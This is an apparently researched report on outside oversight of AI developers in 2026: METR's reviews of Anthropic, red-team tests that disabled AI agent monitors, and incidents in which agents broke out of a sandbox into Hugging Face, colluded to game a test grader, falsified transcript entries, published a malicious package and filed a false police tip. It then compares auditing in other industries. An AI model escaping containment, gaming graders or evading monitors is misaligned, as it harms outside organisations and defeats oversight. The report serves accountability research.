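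Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra adjusts upwards because new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and arrives at roughly 10.

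This is close to the employees' answer, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption about the importance of experiments would change it a lot. If labour mattered less than computing power, for instance, the employees would need to be even faster to double overall progress. The calculation shows that the employees could be right, but a Slack poll is still not a good way to measure this, especially since METR had already found that people misjudge how AI affects their own work.

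Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from the investigation. People at AI companies had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up, and Mowshowitz asks why outsiders, including METR's team, were surprised when the internal data showed it. Insiders seem to have known this before the independent evaluators did. But until someone independent had examined the data, outsiders had no good way to tell an informed warning from a company's enthusiasm for its own product.

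### Evidence that the public can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, mark where a redaction mattered, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

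Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping such details secret, but there is also a safety argument, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating.

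Outsiders can examine the benchmark scores behind the estimate of 1.9, but the redactions make other conclusions harder to check. According to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the project or see the unredacted version, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check why METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration. Both redactions matter for the warning threshold because, under the policy, that threshold depends on what caused a doubling as well as whether it happened.

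Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement is partly about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, so the public lacks some of the evidence needed to decide who is right.

METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The METR team wasn't unanimous, so a second evaluator with the same access could reasonably have reached a different estimate. This makes it harder for readers to rely on METR's account alone. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone else see the full report.

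Redactions had mattered much less in March 2026. Anthropic removed five passages from its sabotage report, and METR said that the hidden information had little influence on its conclusions. By November, METR had far better access, but it also had to withhold much more of what it saw. This access probably improved METR's judgement, but it also meant that readers had to take more of it on trust.

### Four companies and a test of the monitors

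METR also examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without their developer's permission. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Around the same time, METR tested some of Anthropic's safeguards directly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes how a researcher spent weeks working inside the company, trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents by acting as a misbehaving model might. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

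METR nonetheless concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors that could read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. A model usually plans in written reasoning that its developer can read. This argument depends on the model having to write its plans down, and METR had warned in October 2025 that a model might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down. Defeating a set of monitors probably takes more than simple reasoning, but the argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing.

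In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a similar three-week exercise. METR says both this test and the one at Anthropic uncovered new vulnerabilities. Shlegeris distinguishes outsiders who analyse evidence from outsiders who produce it, and METR has done both. It worked largely from Anthropic's own evidence when it reviewed the risk reports, and mostly found weak arguments. Its staff produced new evidence by attacking the monitors, which revealed weaknesses that the companies could then fix.

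### How much METR's agreement shows

METR accepted Anthropic's judgement of the overall level of risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. Its reviews led Anthropic to revise its first report, and also exposed a misreported survey and an unhelpfully worded claim about the speed of research. They changed the reasoning and evidence more than the conclusion about risk.

One explanation is that Anthropic judged the risks correctly, even when it argued for its conclusions badly. Another is that METR would also have accepted a wrong conclusion. We can't tell from the reviews which is right, because nobody knows the true level of risk. An uneventful year would also do little to distinguish a 5% risk of catastrophe from a 0.1% risk, since even at 5% there would be a 95% chance that nothing happened. Months of public use are better evidence about a model's capabilities, because millions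 of people would have the chance to notice a surprising ability.

METR relied on public experience with Opus 4.6 in both March and May, but it can't do that for a model that only the developer's employees use. It will never have such evidence for Anthropic's Model 2 if the company keeps to its plan not to release it. An outside reviewer of such a model will depend more on the developer's tests, or will need permission to run its own.

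The sample is also narrow. METR wrote all five reviews, so any blind spot in its methods could affect them all. The reviews also all concern Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but that was METR's own assessment, not a review of the companies' reports. Developers that let outsiders check their reasoning are probably more confident in it than those that don't, so we can't infer from Anthropic's record how well a less willing company's risk report would hold up.

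## Incidents in 2026 and who detected them

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times. These incidents provide some evidence about who notices a failure and how soon, whereas a reviewer of a risk report has to judge harm that may never happen.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes how an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure. The company detected the attack itself, largely with its own AI. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

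In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security holes. They were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. OpenAI ran them without the filters and automatic reviewers it uses in its products, to measure their full abilities. The agents got out through unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

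OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and decided that the test could continue |
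| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of the software service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 17 | Staff learned of the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the test and, on July 20, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |

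An attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the July 19 alert. That attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI discovered its responsibility for the break-in partly by luck. Hugging Face might have traced the break-in to OpenAI anyway, because its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI first credited its security team with discovering the models' unusual activity, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. But in its technical report, OpenAI disclosed earlier warnings and conceded that some of them could have led to a faster response.

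OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company tested the monitoring on an attack it had already studied. An earlier alert might not have prevented the break-in, since the staff who investigated on June 27 let the test continue.

### What the outside investigators added

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group cheat on the test.

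OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many of them were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's figures support part of METR's explanation, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had solved. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

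OpenAI and METR also describe the agents' tampering with records differently. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all of them apparently small experiments. The two statements may refer to different records. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't address the difference.

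METR's findings depended heavily on what OpenAI supplied. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much fuller set. METR then significantly revised its report.

Three people couldn't read so much text in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it an innocent-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

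Correlated errors were a risk in this investigation. The investigators came from outside OpenAI, but they used a model for much of their reading, and it might share the blind spots of the agents they were studying. METR thinks a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so METR did not check OpenAI's account of how it handled the warnings. A full investigation would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which METR says could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

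### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The tests ran without the safeguards used in Anthropic's products.

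In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. The package registry's security system removed it after about an hour. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported on a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

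Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

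Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system. Khullar and colleagues had found a similar effect when models judged their own patches. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. These monitors caught the other incidents. Separate monitors, which can block actions in real time, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

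On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed another incident, in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that this affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but has since ended. The institute therefore both reported the problem and ran the test that created the opportunity for harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

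### Could tests of a finished model have given a warning?

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. It wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models. It accepts that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can, but argues that an outside evaluator could build expertise in scheming across several companies, read confidential material and publish only its conclusion.

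About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review limited to models awaiting release would not have covered it. OpenAI later found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. Someone reading the training records in June could have seen the problem developing.

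But "could not" is too strong, because the break-in happened during a test that did provoke the dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's containment was inadequate, and nobody there both understood the activity and stopped it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a model OpenAI sold to the public. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often models attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and it could have run a similar test earlier if someone had thought of it.

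Similarly, Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the targets were real. When it later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Testing a finished model can therefore reveal this behaviour, but the designers of this test already knew what to look for.

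Assessing training runs would give outsiders an earlier chance to notice something unexpected, which is the stronger part of Apollo's argument. Outsiders would still need a way to get the company to act. An OpenAI team had seen the message board in May, seven weeks before the attack, but the information had not reached the people who needed it.

### A police form and a missing filter

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on October 9 were less serious. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data or tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world effects, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

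In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18, it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

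The police system marked the model's tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on September 28. That was 72 days after the model sent it, and the public learned of it 11 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

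The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web. It had ended about four months before Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report.

Unlike a break-in, which a victim may notice, a filter that isn't running doesn't trigger an alert, so someone has to compare the conversations that took place with those the filters checked. An auditor with access to Anthropic's internal records could have made that comparison, but an outsider testing its public products could not. The gap also makes it harder to know whether any harm resulted, because the filters would normally have helped identify dangerous conversations.

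### Why incident reports don't give a detection rate

These disclosures are good evidence that developers can find and report their own failures, though they usually found out late. Anthropic told organisations about intrusions they hadn't noticed, and OpenAI published warnings its staff had mishandled.

| Incident | First known harmful action | Who found it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | About 2 days |
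| The same break-in | July 11 | OpenAI, July 20 | 9 days |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | April, in the earliest case | Anthropic, July 24 | About 3 months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, September 28 | 72 days |

A detection rate is the number of failures found divided by the number that occurred. Incident reports give only the first number. A company that reports five incidents may have found every failure, or only a tenth of them if there were 50. A company that searches harder will also have more to report, so it may look less safe than one that hardly searches.

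Anthropic's second search found all four incidents it already knew about, which is somewhat reassuring. But if the finds are independent, a search with only a 70% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 24% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would find them all about 6% of the time. Both of Anthropic's searches relied on AI to read transcripts, so they may have missed the same things. The false police tip turned up 19 days after Anthropic published the second search's results. This doesn't contradict those results, because Anthropic had ruled out only other incidents of similar or greater severity.

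An absence of reports can also mislead outside reviewers. In its March review, METR took some reassurance from the lack of major incidents with Opus 4.6, but an early version of the model had already broken into outside systems in January without anyone noticing. This shows that a serious incident can stay hidden for months, though it isn't evidence that the public version was dangerous, because it happened during a test without the usual safeguards.

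Measuring a detection rate requires staging a known number of failures and counting how many the monitors catch. Outside testers tried to evade the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found gaps in both.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions beyond internal coding, its earlier focus, to cover reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

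## What audits have achieved in other industries and on automated decisions

AI companies can't count the failures that nobody noticed, so incident reports are a poor measure of how well people find failures. Pollution audits are easier to check because someone can measure the same chimney again. Starting in 2009, economists used such repeat measurements in a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to study how auditors' working arrangements affect what they report.

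### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 court order required Gujarat's heavily polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke.

This system already had safeguards, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the readings properly at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors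 were presumably not taking them all.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

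Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors under the old system had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% were.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
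| The colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors mostly reported readings just below the limit, so plants appeared to comply without looking suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

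About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

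Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour mainly when they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

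### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the improvement didn't come just from picking more honest firms. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system.

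Auditors reported more pollution under the new system in the first year, before the accuracy bonus began, so random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat visits must together have had some effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped too, but it was introduced at every plant under the new system at the same time, so the researchers had no random comparison group for it. The 80% figure comes from the end of the second year, when all four changes were in place.

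Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors could have pocketed a higher fee if nobody had checked their work. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat visits. Random assignment would have done little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking the readings.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price. India followed with national rules in August 2025. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the government wanted outside help partly because 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant.

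The rules published by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the plants they inspect. But they leave the amount and method of auditors' payment to later guidelines. They also include audits commissioned by companies among an auditor's duties, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. India has therefore adopted random assignment from the Gujarat package nationally without yet settling how auditors are paid, and we can't predict from the experiment how well that will work.

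### When the manufacturer certifies its own product

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives did this work on the FAA's behalf. Two of the company's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

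In a summary of its inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's leaders blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation", meaning the divided loyalties of the authorised representatives, among the report's five main themes. (The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report.)

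In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the representatives who answered reported feeling undue pressure.

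Inspectors with more independence might have reported the test result. But they might not have stopped the aircraft if they had only checked it against the rules, because it complied with them. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, according to Good Morning America. The FAA also misjudged the danger when it could have acted alone. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

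In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers. The FAA had already taken over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and it did all of these inspections until September 2025, when it began letting Boeing do some of them again. Regulators and Congress still allowed manufacturers to do some certification work, partly because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do it all itself.

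Carmakers that sell in the United States test their cars' emissions in a laboratory and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which repeats some of the tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests by California's regulator.

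The cars' software detected the laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year before admitting to regulators in September 2015 that it had used such software. It had installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

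The regulator was independent of Volkswagen, but repeating the company's test could only produce the same wrong answer. The researchers found the problem because they ran a different test. Their client, the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, hadn't suspected fraud. It had expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and hoped to use the result to argue for tighter rules in Europe.

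This is the closest industrial parallel to evaluation awareness in AI models, though engineers programmed the cars to recognise a test, while a model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. The European Union now requires on-road tests as well as laboratory ones. Tests built from real conversations serve a similar purpose for AI.

### An outside auditor with a large client

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in separate partnerships. In November 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

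In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business. Nobody can prove that the consulting fees caused the bad audits. The risk to Andersen's reputation should have discouraged bad audits, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that inspects the auditors of public companies and can fine those auditors. It also limited the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The new body's inspections somewhat resemble the repeat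 visits in Gujarat, although inspectors mostly review an auditor's files rather than redo the whole audit.

### Publishing error rates for face analysis

In the next three cases, outsiders examined software that makes or influences decisions about people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only ordinary customer access to the programs.

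An overall error rate would have hidden the main problem, which was the high error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program misclassified about 6% of faces overall, but about 21% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The programs from IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same three companies and added two that the first study hadn't named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

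| Company | Named in the first study | First test (2017) | Second test (August 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of seeing the results. This suggests that publicity can get a company to fix a fault even when the auditor has no legal power. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody chose at random which companies to name. Kairos and Amazon have no earlier results, so we can't tell whether they had been improving too. A company that knows the benchmark may also improve more on its photographs than on others.

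IBM's own figure can also be compared with the outside researchers' result. In early 2018, IBM announced that its new program made nearly ten times fewer errors on a similar set of photographs that IBM had assembled. In the researchers' second test, errors on darker-skinned women had fallen only by about half. The two tests used different photographs and possibly different settings, so IBM's claim may have been honest, but a customer who relied on it might have expected far better results than the program gave on the original photographs.

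Amazon disputed the results, arguing that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity and that the researchers hadn't tested its latest version. In December 2019, the US standards institute NIST published a much larger test of face matching, covering 189 programs, and found that many produced more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. In June 2020, during protests over police racism, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to US police. Two years later, Microsoft announced it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature. The audits contributed to the pressure on these companies, but the protests make it hard to say how much.

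### A hospital alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sells a model that reads patients' records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

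They applied the model to the records of 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alarm threshold that Michigan's hospitals used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

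Part of the gap came from what each side counted. The Michigan team left out any warning that came after a doctor had begun treating the patient, because such a warning is of little use. Epic had identified cases of sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that its definition wasn't clinically meaningful. Epic disputed the study. Even if both sides were honest, the developer's figure could mislead a hospital that wanted to know whether the alarm would help its doctors.

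The Michigan hospitals were customers, so the researchers already had the model's scores and could compare them with what happened to patients. They didn't need the model's code or Epic's permission to inspect it. But their result came from a single health system. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a later study of several hospitals, which found that the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more other illnesses or more cancer. An AUROC from one place, whether the developer's or an outsider's, is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do elsewhere.

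In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes addressed both problems outsiders had found. But hospitals had been using the earlier version for years before anyone published a large independent test.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

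Since July 2023, under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose job candidates has had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

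Few employers have published audit reports. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although nearly all of them use software to handle job applications.

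An employer that hasn't published an audit may not have broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can override a human's conclusion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer can therefore avoid an independent audit by judging that its own tool isn't covered, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

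About 83% of the published audits were also missing the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, another 60 applicants hadn't given their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 160, or 0.25, and their impact ratio would be 0.5. If it selected them all, the rate would be 100 out of 160, or 0.625, and the ratio would be 1.25. An audit could therefore publish a ratio of 0.8 when women were actually at a large disadvantage or even at an advantage.

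Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

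Some audits didn't test the tool's real decisions. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too little real data, and in at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will be about equal across groups, however biased the tool is. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' backgrounds were unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

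These auditors were independent in the ordinary sense, but the law let them answer too narrow a question. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was unfavorable (below 0.8), but nobody had to act on these results.

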